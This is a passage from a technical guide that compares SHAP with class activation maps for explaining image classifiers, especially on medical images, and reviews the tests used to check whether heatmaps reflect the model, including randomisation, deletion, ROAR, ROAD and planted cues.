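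Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the problem also occurs outside the worst case. In a very simple family of curves with one random coefficient, the sign of the attribution disagreed with the slope of the model in 25% to 50% of cases. They also trained ten convolutional networks on each of MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), with average accuracies of 99%, 90% and 80%. For 20 test images and a sample of ten pixels, they varied each pixel by up to 10% of its range and recorded the output. They then checked whether the attributions predicted the direction of the change and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the pixel.

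On both image tasks, SHAP, integrated gradients, LIME, plain gradients and gradients averaged over noisy copies of the image all performed close to random guessing, although the last three sometimes did much better on tabular data. The image experiments are therefore not evidence that SHAP is worse than the other methods. The setup was also unfavourable to SHAP, because the software hid groups of pixels while the test was about single pixels. Physicians and developers usually ask about a whole region, and these experiments don't measure how well SHAP works for that.

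The theorem also does not cover what happens when a region changes completely to its baseline, if the baseline is a single fixed image. The SHAP calculation includes the effect of that change, but averages it with the region's effects when other regions are hidden.

### Querying the network directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely, then running the network on inputs that answer it. To find out whether a pixel matters, the user draws random values for it within the range of interest and checks whether the output changes. Given a known limit on how steeply the output can change, enough draws will detect any sizeable effect with probability as close to 1 as the user likes, without false positives.

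The number of model runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels that vary independently. In one example, a watermark covers ten pixels, and the user wants to know whether changing them by 5% can alter the output by more than 1%. If there is a suitable limit on how steeply the model's output can change, about 20,000 runs detect such an effect more than 90% of the time. An entire region of a radiograph has far too many pixels for this guarantee.

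Testing one suspected region takes less computation than estimating SHAP values for the whole image. A developer who suspects the metal marker can cover it with the dark background beside it and run the network again. The result still depends on the replacement, so it is worth repeating the test with blur and with the same corner from several other radiographs. If the output falls by a similar amount each time, the marker is a more likely cause than the replacement. SHAP can help find regions to test, but the direct test measures the effect of removing them.

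## How to choose between SHAP and a class activation map

The choice depends on the question, on how much of the network is accessible and on how many images need explaining. The two families differ as follows:

| | Class activation map | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Activity in one layer, weighted for the class | Average change in the output as regions of the image appear |
| Unit and sign | Rescaled to 0–1, usually without negative values | Units of the explained output, positive and negative |
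| Resolution | The layer's grid, such as 10 by 10 | Whatever regions the user chooses, down to single pixels |
| Do values sum to the output? | Only in special cases, such as a signed, unscaled CAM, and apart from the bias | Yes, after adding the base value, with most estimation methods |
| Baseline | None for most variants | Always needed, and can change the map |
| Access needed | Feature maps, with weights or gradients | Outputs only for Kernel SHAP, the whole network for Deep SHAP |
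| Model types | Convolutional networks; transformers need an adaptation | Any classifier |
| Cost per image | One forward and at most one backward pass for the common variants | Often hundreds or thousands of runs |

When a developer suspects that a classifier relies on a shortcut, the most important difference between the methods is what they measure. SHAP measures how changes to the image itself affect the score, so with a suitable baseline it can trace a high score on a chest X-ray to a metal marker. A class activation map may place that evidence over the lung instead.

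Comparing patients requires values in their original units, because a rescaled heatmap no longer shows how strong the evidence was. For a rough check that the network responds to the chest and not the background, a class activation map is the better choice, because a coarse grid is enough and it takes less computation than SHAP. A hospital that buys a classifier and receives only probabilities can't compute a class activation map, which leaves SHAP.

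### A direct comparison on moving skeletons

Tempel, Groos and colleagues compared SHAP and Grad-CAM on the same networks in *Choose Your Explanation* (2024). The networks classify skeleton data (the positions of body points over time) rather than photographs. They are graph convolutional networks, which combine values from connected body points much as an ordinary convolution combines neighbouring pixels.

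One dataset, NTU RGB+D 60, has 56,880 recordings of 60 actions, such as picking something up. The other has 557 videos of infants aged 9 to 18 weeks with risk factors for cerebral palsy, a movement disorder. The skeletons have 19 body points in the action data and 29 in the infant data.

The team used DeepExplainer, from the SHAP software, with 100 random samples as the baseline. Only 20 samples fitted into the graphics card's memory at once, so they made five passes and combined the results. They took the Grad-CAM values from a late convolutional layer and a late attention layer that emphasises certain body points or moments.

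SHAP and Grad-CAM ranked the body points differently on both datasets, although they sometimes agreed. For example, for an infant with cerebral palsy, SHAP and one Grad-CAM version both ranked the knees highest. Grad-CAM's results also depended on the layer. The rank correlation between its values at the two late layers was only 0.24 on the action dataset and −0.13 on the infant dataset.

The team tested the rankings by altering the network's learned connection weights at the top-ranked body points and measuring how much performance fell. Altering either method's top points generally reduced performance more than altering randomly chosen points. On three actions, Grad-CAM's ranking produced a larger drop overall than SHAP's. SHAP's ranking produced an equal or larger drop at first, but performance stopped falling after about six points for "pick up" and four for "put on a shoe". On the infant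 data, performance fell steadily with SHAP's ranking and sharply with Grad-CAM's ranking from the convolutional layer. Grad-CAM's ranking from the attention layer gave erratic results because that layer selects moments in time and activates all body points together.

Tempel and colleagues warn that this test may favour Grad-CAM. It alters the network at individual body points, which is close to what Grad-CAM measures, while SHAP explains the output relative to the reference samples. *Explainable Fall Detection for Elderly Monitoring via Temporally Stable SHAP* (2026) reports the opposite result with a different test on skeleton data. The test removed the top-ranked inputs, each a body point at a certain time, and gave a higher score when the network's confidence fell further. SHAP scored 0.89 and Grad-CAM 0.82. In both studies, the method whose calculation more closely resembled the test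 did better.

Grad-CAM was much faster than SHAP. On the infant data it took 0.35 hours, compared with 3.25 for SHAP, and on one class of the action data it took 0.06 hours, compared with 3.22. The SHAP times are for only one of the five passes. At the same speed, all five passes, which cover the 100 reference samples, would take about 16 hours on either dataset, or roughly 46 and 270 times as long as Grad-CAM, respectively.

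### Comparisons on images

*Evaluation of Similarity of Image Explanations Produced by SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM* (Yavtukhovskyi and Tretynyk, 2025) compared the three methods on mammograms with a ResNet-18 and on ImageNet photographs with a VGG-16. The regions the methods highlighted overlapped by less than half on average, and the results differed considerably between the datasets and networks.

Their measure of overlap is the area that both maps highlight divided by the area that at least one highlights. This measure is strict because two equally large regions that share two thirds of their area score only 0.5. Two regions that each cover a fifth of the image would score about 0.11 by chance. A score of "less than half" can therefore mean anything from chance overlap to substantial agreement, but it does show that the methods are not interchangeable.

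Kuszewska and Charytanowicz (2026), in *Comparative analysis of interpretable artificial intelligence methods*, measured time and fidelity, a score for how well the explanation reflects the model's decision, with 1 as the best value:

| Images | Grad-CAM, seconds | SHAP, seconds | Grad-CAM, fidelity | SHAP, fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 0.158 | 24.248 | 0.682 | 0.725 |
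| Brain MRI scans | 0.468 | 28.293 | 0.950 | 0.804 |
| X-rays of wheat grains | 0.113 | 13.067 | 0.717 | 0.898 |

SHAP had higher fidelity on two datasets and Grad-CAM on one. Which method scores higher can also depend on the measure. On the handwritten characters, Grad-CAM scored 0.719 and SHAP 0.325 for how well each captured the most influential features.

In *MorphoSHAP*, Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026) compared Kernel SHAP with Grad-CAM on five image datasets, averaging results over three networks for each dataset. They removed pixels in order of importance, which should lower the predicted probability quickly, and also added them in that order, which should raise it quickly. Kernel SHAP with 50 superpixels beat Grad-CAM in nine of the ten comparisons, but it lost nine of the ten when they replaced the superpixels with a crude split into light and dark regions. The choice of regions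 mattered at least as much as the choice between SHAP and Grad-CAM. These tests may also favour SHAP because, like SHAP, they change which parts of the image are visible.

On ImageNet, Kernel SHAP took 0.82 seconds per image and Grad-CAM took 0.02 seconds. SHAP therefore took about 40 times as long, compared with 60 to 150 times as long in the table above, so its running time depends heavily on its settings.

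### Why faithful methods can disagree

Suppose a network's last feature map has two cells, one over the lung and one over a metal marker at the edge of the radiograph. The marker raises the lung cell from 0 to 2, its own cell stays at 0, and the class score is the sum of the cells. The class activation map gives the lung 2 and the marker 0. SHAP, with a baseline that erases the marker, gives the marker 2 and the lung 0. The maps don't overlap, but both are correct, because the class activation map shows where the last layer was active and SHAP shows which part of the image caused that activity.

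*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) gives a more general reason why methods disagree. It shows that eight methods, including Kernel SHAP, LIME and plain gradients but not Grad-CAM, each fit a simple function to the model over some range of inputs. A plain gradient's range is tiny changes to the image, while Kernel SHAP's includes images with large parts hidden. The paper proves that no single method can fit the model faithfully over every range.

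Suppose an effusion score stays at 1 until more than half of the fluid is removed and then drops to 0. The gradient is correctly zero, because a small change has no effect. The SHAP value of the whole effusion is also correct at 1, because removing all of it lowers the score by 1.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

Two methods can agree because they share a procedure. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) found a rank correlation of 0.90 between Kernel SHAP and LIME on images. Both methods hide superpixels and fit a linear regression to the network's outputs. If the network responds to the mask instead of the missing content, both maps can contain the same error. The paper found a correlation of only 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. Those two methods rank thousands of individual pixels,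 and noise affects that ranking far more than it affects a ranking of superpixels.

Enlarging a coarse grid into a smooth map also spreads similar values over large areas, which can raise the correlation between maps even when the networks use different details. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) suggests this as a possible reason for the high agreement between Grad-CAM maps from networks of the same architecture.

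Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions that the model could plausibly be. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, they prove that many popular explanations are not informative when the model is complex. Two uninformative explanations could match perfectly and still reveal very little about the network.

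### Does SHAP show why and Grad-CAM where?

Tempel and colleagues suggest that SHAP gives the "why" behind a decision and Grad-CAM the "where". Their study partly supports this, because its inputs were named quantities: the position, velocity and acceleration of each body point, and the bones between points. SHAP gave each quantity its own value, so it could show that a knee's acceleration mattered more than its position. Grad-CAM could not do this at a late layer, because the network had already merged the inputs.

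Image regions have no names and are identified only by location, so a SHAP map, like a class activation map, shows where the important regions are. It also shows how much each region raised or lowered the class score. In *A Comparative Study of Explainable AI Methods*, Devireddy (2025) compared maps for seven animal photographs by eye. SHAP tended to cover the whole animal, while Grad-CAM often concentrated on the face or head. Both results are about location, and seven photographs are too few to establish a pattern.

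Prabhakaran and colleagues try to describe what the network responds to, as well as where. MorphoSHAP divides the image into connected light and dark shapes, estimates a SHAP value for each, and labels it by size and form, for instance as a small circle or a large elongated structure. This describes the evidence better than a heatmap does, but it doesn't explain the decision, because different structures can have the same label. On a chest radiograph, for example, a rib and a chest tube are both elongated. The method may also work less well for networks that rely on fine texture.

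### Shap-CAM and ShapleyCAM

Two methods combine SHAP with class activation maps by applying the Shapley value to feature maps instead of pixels. Both treat each position in the feature-map grid as a player. Hiding a position changes the value there in every feature map at once.

*Shap-CAM* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) sets hidden cells to the average of the feature map and records the class probability. It estimates the Shapley values from 10,000 random orders of the cells. VGG-16 has 196 cells in its last convolutional layer, so this takes nearly two million runs of the later layers for one image.

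On 2,000 ImageNet photographs, keeping only the region that Shap-CAM highlighted lowered the class probability by 28.0% on average, compared with 31.5% for Score-CAM and 47.8% for Grad-CAM. But the figures for the older methods are identical to those in the Score-CAM paper, so the team may have copied them instead of testing every method on the same photographs. Shap-CAM was hardly better than Grad-CAM at locating objects: with VGG-16, 40.45% of its map's total strength fell inside the box around the object, compared with 39.95% for Grad-CAM.

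Using each feature map's average as the baseline causes a problem in networks with global average pooling. When every cell is hidden, the pooled means stay the same, so the network gives the same probability as it does for the original image. The Shapley values then sum to zero however confident the network is.

Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, avoids sampling. ShapleyCAM approximates the output by a quadratic function of the activations, for which the Shapley values have a simple formula:

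φ(j) = Σₖ [gₖ(j) − ½hₖ(j)] Aₖ(j).

Here Aₖ(j) is the activation of feature map k at position j, and gₖ(j) is its gradient. The term hₖ(j) comes from multiplying the matrix of second derivatives by the activations, so it reflects how positions interact. Leaving it out gives HiResCAM.

If a feature map has two cells with activations of 2 and 3, and the output is their product, 6, then the gradients are 3 and 2. HiResCAM gives each cell 6, for a total of 12, which is twice the output. The h terms are also 3 and 2, so the formula gives (3 − 1.5) × 2 = 3 and (2 − 1) × 3 = 3, the exact Shapley values. However, the standard version of ShapleyCAM averages the bracketed terms over the feature map, as Grad-CAM averages gradients. The average is 1.25, which changes the values to 2.5 and 3.75. Only ShapleyCAM-H, the variant without averaging, keeps the Shapley values.

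In a pooling network, the class score is linear in the last feature maps, so its second derivatives are zero and ShapleyCAM gives the same map as CAM. Cai gets a different map by explaining the class score plus the logarithm of the class probability.

Cai tested 12 networks on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The main measure runs from 0 to 100 and combines how well the highlighted region preserves the network's confidence, how consistent the map is and how little of the image it highlights. On ResNet-50, ShapleyCAM scored 78.77 and Grad-CAM 78.64, and the gains on most other networks were about as small. The full set took 40 minutes with ShapleyCAM and 30 with Grad-CAM. Neither hybrid removes the basic limit of a class activation map, because its values still belong to cells of a late layer, not to parts of the image.

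### Vision transformers

A vision transformer represents each patch of the image by a token, which is a list of numbers. The standard design adds a class token that doesn't correspond to any patch. In every layer, a step called attention updates each token with information from all the others. At the end, only the class token goes to the output layer.

Grad-CAM needs a feature map, and a transformer has no single equivalent. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, list six places in each layer that could supply one, including the tokens before attention and the attention weights. The user must also choose a layer and decide whether the gradients come from the patch tokens or the class token. The researchers count well over 100 plausible versions of Grad-CAM for one standard network, ViT-B/16. For a single photograph of a terrier, some versions highlighted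 the dog, others its surroundings, and some produced maps that looked almost inverted.

The last layer is the usual choice for a class activation map in a convolutional network, but it can be the worst one in a transformer. After the final attention step, the patch tokens can no longer affect the score, so their gradients are zero. Maps that use these gradients come out nearly blank.

Wall and colleagues read 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a related method to transformers. Of these, 101 cited only methods for convolutional networks, and only 26 justified their adaptation or explicitly relied on an earlier one. If a paper doesn't report the layer, the place within it and the source of the gradients, readers can't reproduce the heatmap or tell whether the authors picked the best-looking of many.

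The Swin Transformer is an easier case because it averages its tokens before the output layer, much like a pooling network. On the smallest version, Grad-CAM applied just before the averaging scored 75.1 on Cai's combined measure, compared with 45.4 for random weights. When applied earlier in the last block, most class activation methods did no better than random weights.

Kernel SHAP and the partition explainer work on transformers without adaptation because they use only the model's outputs. A transformer can also run with hidden patches left out of its input. Deep SHAP is harder to apply because it needs a rule for every type of layer, including attention.

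### A decision procedure

1. **Decide whether a heatmap is necessary.** If the question is about one suspected region, such as a metal marker, covering it and running the network again gives a more direct answer than either family.

2. **Check the access.** If only the outputs are available, use the partition explainer or Kernel SHAP on superpixels. With full access to a convolutional network, both families are possible. For a transformer, start with an output-only SHAP method, or use Grad-CAM just before the pooling step if there is one.

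3. **Match the method to the purpose.** To see roughly where a convolutional network responds, use a class activation map. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) recommends Grad-CAM-style methods as a fast first diagnostic. CAM is enough for a pooling network, and HiResCAM is safer when the network ends in one fully connected layer. To find out which parts of the image raised or lowered the output, and by how much, use SHAP with a baseline that fits the question.

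4. **Estimate the time.** At the speeds that Kuszewska and Charytanowicz measured on brain scans with a DenseNet-121, 200 images take about a minute and a half with Grad-CAM and an hour and a half with SHAP. For 100,000 images, the times are 13 hours and 33 days. SHAP is practical for a few hundred errors, but a large archive requires a class activation map or a trained explainer such as FastSHAP.

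5. **Combine them when the archive is large and the question is about causes.** Compute class activation maps for all the images, then run SHAP on those with unexpected highlights and on a random sample of the rest, since a shortcut can also produce a normal-looking map. Where the two methods disagree, hide the disputed region and measure the change in the output.

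## How to test whether a heatmap reflects the model

Hiding a disputed region and running the network again tests only whether that region matters to the output for that image. Before relying on a method for thousands of images, a developer needs to know whether its heatmaps depend on what the network learned and whether the regions they highlight affect the output. The first test is to randomise the network, because this takes little computation and can rule a method out. The next tests are deleting regions, planting a known cue and repeating the explanation. None of these tests compares the heatmap with an expert's markings, because agreement with an expert is evidence only that the heatmap is plausible.

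### Randomise the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, start from the observation that a network's weights hold everything it has learned. If the weights become random, a heatmap that explains the trained network should change. Their procedure is:

1. Compute heatmaps for a set of images with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers and compute the heatmaps again.
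3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until the whole network is random.
4. At each step, measure how similar the new maps are to the original ones.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tests whether a heatmap changes when a network's trained weights are replaced with random ones. The test covered Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet photographs, and smaller networks for handwritten digits and clothing. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network, failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. Both produced almost the same map with random weights as with trained ones. Their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network.

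The result for integrated gradients depends on how similarity is measured. A bird in one photograph remained recognisable in the map after several blocks of layers had been randomised. But the positive and negative values were scrambled, and the rank correlation between the signed maps fell to about zero almost immediately. Grad-CAM doesn't pass on every measure either. On Inception v3, Grad-CAM and the two guided methods had some of the highest scores for structural similarity (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch. Grad-CAM maps are coarse and smooth, which may be enough to give any two of them a high SSIM score.

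There is no agreed threshold for passing the randomisation test. In *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), the maps from trained and fully random networks had an average correlation of 0.278 on 100 photographs, and the regions they highlighted overlapped by only 4%. The paper treats this as a pass. *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle* uses a more informative reference, the correlation between the original map and the map of a different image. If randomising the network lowers the correlation to that level, little of the original explanation is left.

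A heatmap can't explain a prediction if it stays the same when the prediction changes. In the same study, LeGrad, a method for vision transformers, failed in this way. Randomising the last block of the network changed the predicted class for between a third and two thirds of the images, but LeGrad's maps still correlated with the originals at above 0.93.

### SHAP under randomisation

Adebayo and colleagues did not test SHAP. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) tested two variants of SHAP in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*: Deep SHAP and expected gradients, which their software calls DeepLift SHAP and Gradient SHAP. Expected gradients multiplies gradients by the difference between each pixel and its baseline value. This difference doesn't depend on the network, but it contains the outlines of the picture.

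The team measured the effect with integrated gradients, which use the same multiplier. The image stayed visible in the map as they randomised an Inception network. Removing the multiplier made the maps look random from the third randomised layer onwards and roughly halved their structural similarity to the originals. They conclude that the multiplier also explains why expected gradients fail on images. Both SHAP variants responded to randomisation without the multiplier.

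Leaving out the multiplier is a useful check, but the remaining values no longer add up to the change in the output, so they aren't SHAP values. The signed rank correlation for integrated gradients fell to near zero with or without the multiplier, so the values had changed even where the heatmap looked the same. A developer testing a SHAP method should compare signed values, because absolute values preserve the outlines and hide the change.

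Neither study covers Kernel SHAP or the partition explainer. These methods use only the network's outputs, so their values change whenever randomisation changes the outputs for the masked images. But a superpixel map can look convincing even with a random network, because superpixel borders follow the edges in the image. Here too, the test has to compare the values rather than the map's general appearance.

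### Shuffle the labels

The second test by Adebayo and colleagues trains a new network on the same images with randomly shuffled labels, so the network can only memorise which label belongs to which image. They trained it until it predicted the shuffled label for more than 95% of the training images, while its accuracy on new images was no better than guessing. If its heatmaps match those of the network trained on the correct labels, the method reveals nothing about the relationship between images and labels.

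Gradients and Grad-CAM passed again, and the Grad-CAM maps became more fragmented. Guided backpropagation still gave positive values to most of a handwritten digit, so a person could easily have accepted its map as an explanation. Integrated gradients also kept the shape of the digit, although many values changed sign.

This test requires a full training run, and memorising shuffled labels for a large set of radiographs may take longer than normal training. A few thousand images are enough if the comparison network is trained on the same images with their correct labels.

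### Why randomisation can't rank methods

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that the result depends on the images. An MNIST picture contains only a handwritten digit. A random network responds to the digit because there is nothing else to respond to, and the trained network uses the digit because it determines the label. The heatmaps for the two networks can therefore look the same even when both are correct.

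To separate these effects, they erased the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect whether anything was missing. Guided backpropagation then gave visibly different maps for the trained and the random network. They conclude that the method may have failed earlier because of the task. Their evidence is example images for two methods, plain gradients and guided backpropagation, so it shows that a method's test result can change with the task, but not how often this happens. They accept that a map must depend on the model, but worry that the test is too weak to distinguish between methods that pass.

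Chest radiographs may have the same problem. The ribs and the heart have strong edges in almost the same place in every image, so a random network and a good one could both respond there.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, identify two further faults. The first is that a method that produces noise passes easily, because two maps of unrelated noise have almost no similarity. This favors plain gradients, which are noisy in deep networks.

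The second fault is that randomising from the output downwards leaves much of the network intact. In the radiograph classifier, the first step replaces the weights of the effusion output but not the 1,024 feature maps. A cell that is zero in every feature map therefore stays zero in the class activation map, whatever the new weights are. Networks with skip connections, which carry values past a layer unchanged, retain even more. When the team randomised one layer of a ResNet-34, its class scores remained strongly correlated with the original ones. A faithful map should then also change little, and so would do badly on the test.

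Using 1,000 ImageNet photographs, researchers found that guided backpropagation did worse than plain gradients when they randomised the model's weights, but clearly better when they blurred the highlighted regions and measured the fall in the model's output. They therefore recommend using randomisation only to check whether a map responds to the weights at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

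### Delete and insert regions

Unlike randomisation, which changes the network, deletion and insertion change the image. Deletion removes pixels in the order the heatmap ranks them, most important first, and insertion adds them in the same order. The network's output is plotted after each step. A better heatmap gives a smaller area under the deletion curve and a larger area under the insertion curve. Prabhakaran and colleagues used both tests to compare SHAP with Grad-CAM.

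Suppose a radiograph has four regions of equal size: the fluid, a metal marker, the heart and the background. One heatmap ranks them in that order, and another ranks them in reverse. The network gives these effusion probabilities:

| Share hidden | Fluid hidden first | Fluid hidden last |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 25% | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 75% | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 100% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
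| **Area under the curve** | **0.30** | **0.70** |

Each step covers a quarter of the image, so the area for the first ranking is 0.25 × (0.65 + 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.10) = 0.30, where each number in brackets is the average probability over one step. The first heatmap is better by this test.

If both tests use the same fill, inserting regions in one order produces the same images as deleting them in the opposite order. The insertion curve for the first ranking is therefore the last column read from bottom to top: 0.10, 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.90, with an area of 0.70. It also follows that random rankings have equal insertion and deletion areas on average. For a useful heatmap, the insertion area minus the deletion area should be clearly above zero, and here it is 0.40.

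One curve is weak evidence about a method, so the developer averages the result over many images. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) reports that integrated gradients produced the fastest initial fall in the output before the curve levelled off, a pattern the average area would have hidden. The first part of the curve is worth reporting separately, since people look mainly at the brightest regions. For findings the network predicts are absent, the test should use the class score instead of the probability, because a probability of 0.02 can hardly fall any further but the score can.

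The most serious flaw in testing a heatmap by altering pixels, as with SHAP, is that the model's output can fall because the altered image is unlike the images it was trained on. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. When they trained new networks on images altered in the same way, accuracy was 63.53%. Most of the information was still in the images, but the original network couldn't use it.

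*Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) found that heatmaps from a completely randomised network did slightly better on the deletion test than random heatmaps. A small advantage over chance can therefore come from the network's architecture alone.

### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues designed ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) to take the strangeness of the images out of the test:

1. Compute a heatmap for every training and test image.
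2. Replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images and compare it with the accuracy after removing random pixels.

A method passes if removing the pixels it ranks highest lowers accuracy more than removing random pixels. On three sets of photographs, gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random removal and often did worse. Two methods that combine many noisy copies of a gradient map passed easily. The study did not include SHAP or Grad-CAM.

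The team also checked ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of which determined the label. They used the worst possible ranking, with the 12 irrelevant features first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as it would for a good ranking, but with retraining it did not fall until the informative features began to be removed.

But the retrained network isn't the network that produced the heatmaps. If a classifier uses a metal marker and ignores the fluid, a faithful map highlights the marker, and the test removes it. The retrained network can then learn to use the fluid, so its accuracy may hardly change and the faithful map appears to fail. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not drop until every redundant source of the information is gone. The test also takes a lot of computation. They created 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each.

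The only ROAR result here for SHAP comes from *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), which used CIFAR-10. With Deep SHAP's ranking, accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels had been removed. Grad-CAM did much better, but the team suspected that its smooth maps helped. When they smoothed another method's maps, that method improved to about the same level.

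*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) reports that blurring a heatmap improved its ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, even though blurring uses only the map and so can't add information about the network. The shape of the removed area is a likely reason. Networks retrained on bird photographs with a random half of the pixels removed were right 71% of the time, but only 28% of the time when the removed half was one random block. Removing scattered pixels leaves enough neighbouring pixels to show what was there, while removing a block can take out the whole bird. ROAR therefore favours coarse maps such as Grad-CAM over pixel-level SHAP maps, regardless of which is more faithful.

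### Replace pixels less conspicuously

Retraining creates another problem, because the network can learn to infer the label from the shape of the removed area. If a heatmap outlines a horse perfectly, removing the highlighted pixels leaves a horse-shaped hole. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this problem on CIFAR-10 in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. They trained a network on only the shapes of the removed areas, and it reached almost 80% accuracy, against 85% for a network trained on the full images.

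ROAD (RemOve And Debias) makes removed pixels harder to detect by replacing each one with a weighted average of its neighbours, plus a little noise. The four direct neighbours have a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12 each. If the direct neighbours have a brightness of 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the new value before noise is 4 × 0.6/6 + 4 × 0.3/12 = 0.5. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, the software solves their equations together.

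ROAD's new way of filling in removed pixels made the test more consistent. With a fixed colour, removing the most important pixels first and removing the least important first gave unrelated rankings of eight methods, with a correlation of −0.01. With the new fill and retraining, the correlation was 0.61. Retraining made little difference to the rankings, so ROAD leaves it out, which cut the time to test one method from more than an hour to 33 seconds.

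Coarse maps still tend to score better under ROAD. Song and colleagues found that blurring the maps improved the ROAD result in 78 of 81 comparisons. Like inpainting, ROAD's fill can also restore the evidence it is meant to remove. Inside a large white effusion, the replacement pixels are white too, so a weak result may mean that the fluid was still visible.

In *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, Jaheen (2026) used ROAD on mammograms, removing pixels covering up to 20% of the breast, once starting with the most highlighted and once with the least. In 94% to 99% of the views, the malignancy score fell further when the most highlighted pixels were removed first. Jaheen also measured the effect of filling in the lesion from the surrounding tissue, then subtracted the average effect of filling in up to five regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. This accounts for the damage that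 any such replacement does. The same control is easy to add when testing a suspected region on a chest radiograph.

### A breast MRI case study

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) examined how much the details of a deletion test affect its result. They trained a vision transformer to classify breast MRI scans as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. The dataset had 1,022 single-breast scans, 116 of them in the test set. The model classified 57% of the test scans correctly, and its AUROC for malignant lesions was 0.81.

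Researchers compared seven heatmap methods by hiding patches in steps of 5% and recording the model's confidence. They hid the patches in four ways: filling them with black, white, or the darkest value in each scan, or leaving them out of the transformer's calculations. The black and white fills were far outside the normal range of brightness. The table gives the area under the resulting deletion curve, where lower is better. Gradient attention rollout combines the attention weights of all layers with gradients for the class.

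| Ranking | Black | White | Darkest value | Patches left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

Grad-CAM is hardly better than random and HiResCAM is slightly worse when the patches are blacked out, but both are clearly better than random when the patches are left out. The black fill appears to have destroyed the model's confidence whichever patches it covered, since all four areas are close to one third, the value expected from guessing among three classes. A team that used only black patches could have concluded that none of these heatmaps worked.

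The order of the two best methods also changed with the fill, but their confidence intervals overlap widely, so this is weak evidence that either is better. Both scored better than HiResCAM in every column. HiResCAM's guarantee holds for certain convolutional networks but not for this transformer, so the result doesn't contradict it. Grad-CAM's maps were also more diffuse, which may improve scores on deletion tests for the reason Song and colleagues give.

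The choice of class had an even larger effect. Some attention maps are the same for every class, so Poolpol and colleagues also tested versions of the other methods with maps averaged over all three classes. With the patches left out, Grad-CAM's area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, moving it from joint first to last among the methods, though still ahead of random. These versions also used absolute gradients instead of dropping negative values, so the averaging may not account for the whole change. Even so, it would be unfair to compare a map for "malignant" with a map for no particular class and credit the difference to the method.

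Poolpol and colleagues note that the result can also depend on the patch size and on whether the test measures confidence in the predicted class or the true class, but they did not vary either. The choice of class matters when the model is wrong. If the model classifies a malignant lesion as benign, a map for "benign" explains the error, and the test of that map should measure confidence in "benign".

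### Plant a known cue

A deletion test has no correct answer to compare with, because nobody knows in advance which regions the network uses. The developer can create one by building a task with only one useful cue. For chest radiographs, one way is:

1. Assign each image a new label at random, so that the anatomy says nothing about the label.
2. Add a small square to every image with a positive label, at a random position.
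3. Train a network on these images and confirm that it classifies new ones correctly.
4. Remove the square from some test images and add it to others, and check that the predictions follow it.
5. Compute heatmaps and count how often the peak falls on the square.

The fourth step is essential because the test is valid only if the network uses the cue. A 32-by-32-pixel square covers 1% of the radiograph, so a random peak would fall inside it in about 1 of 100 images. A method whose heatmap peaks inside the square in 95 of 100 images is clearly locating the cue.

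Yona and Greenfeld built several tasks to test whether heatmaps reflect the model. In one, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to images of digits. They trained one network to name the digit and another to name the added shape, and both were right for 99% of test images. The two networks received the same images but had to use different parts of them. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second.

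They also joined pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, in random order. The label depended only on the object from the first of two groups, here the espresso. The trained network classified about 77% of the pairs correctly, and the published maps highlighted the espresso but not the baboon. Maps from a network with random weights highlighted both. These tasks are harder than one with a single planted square because the map must leave out a second object that is just as conspicuous.

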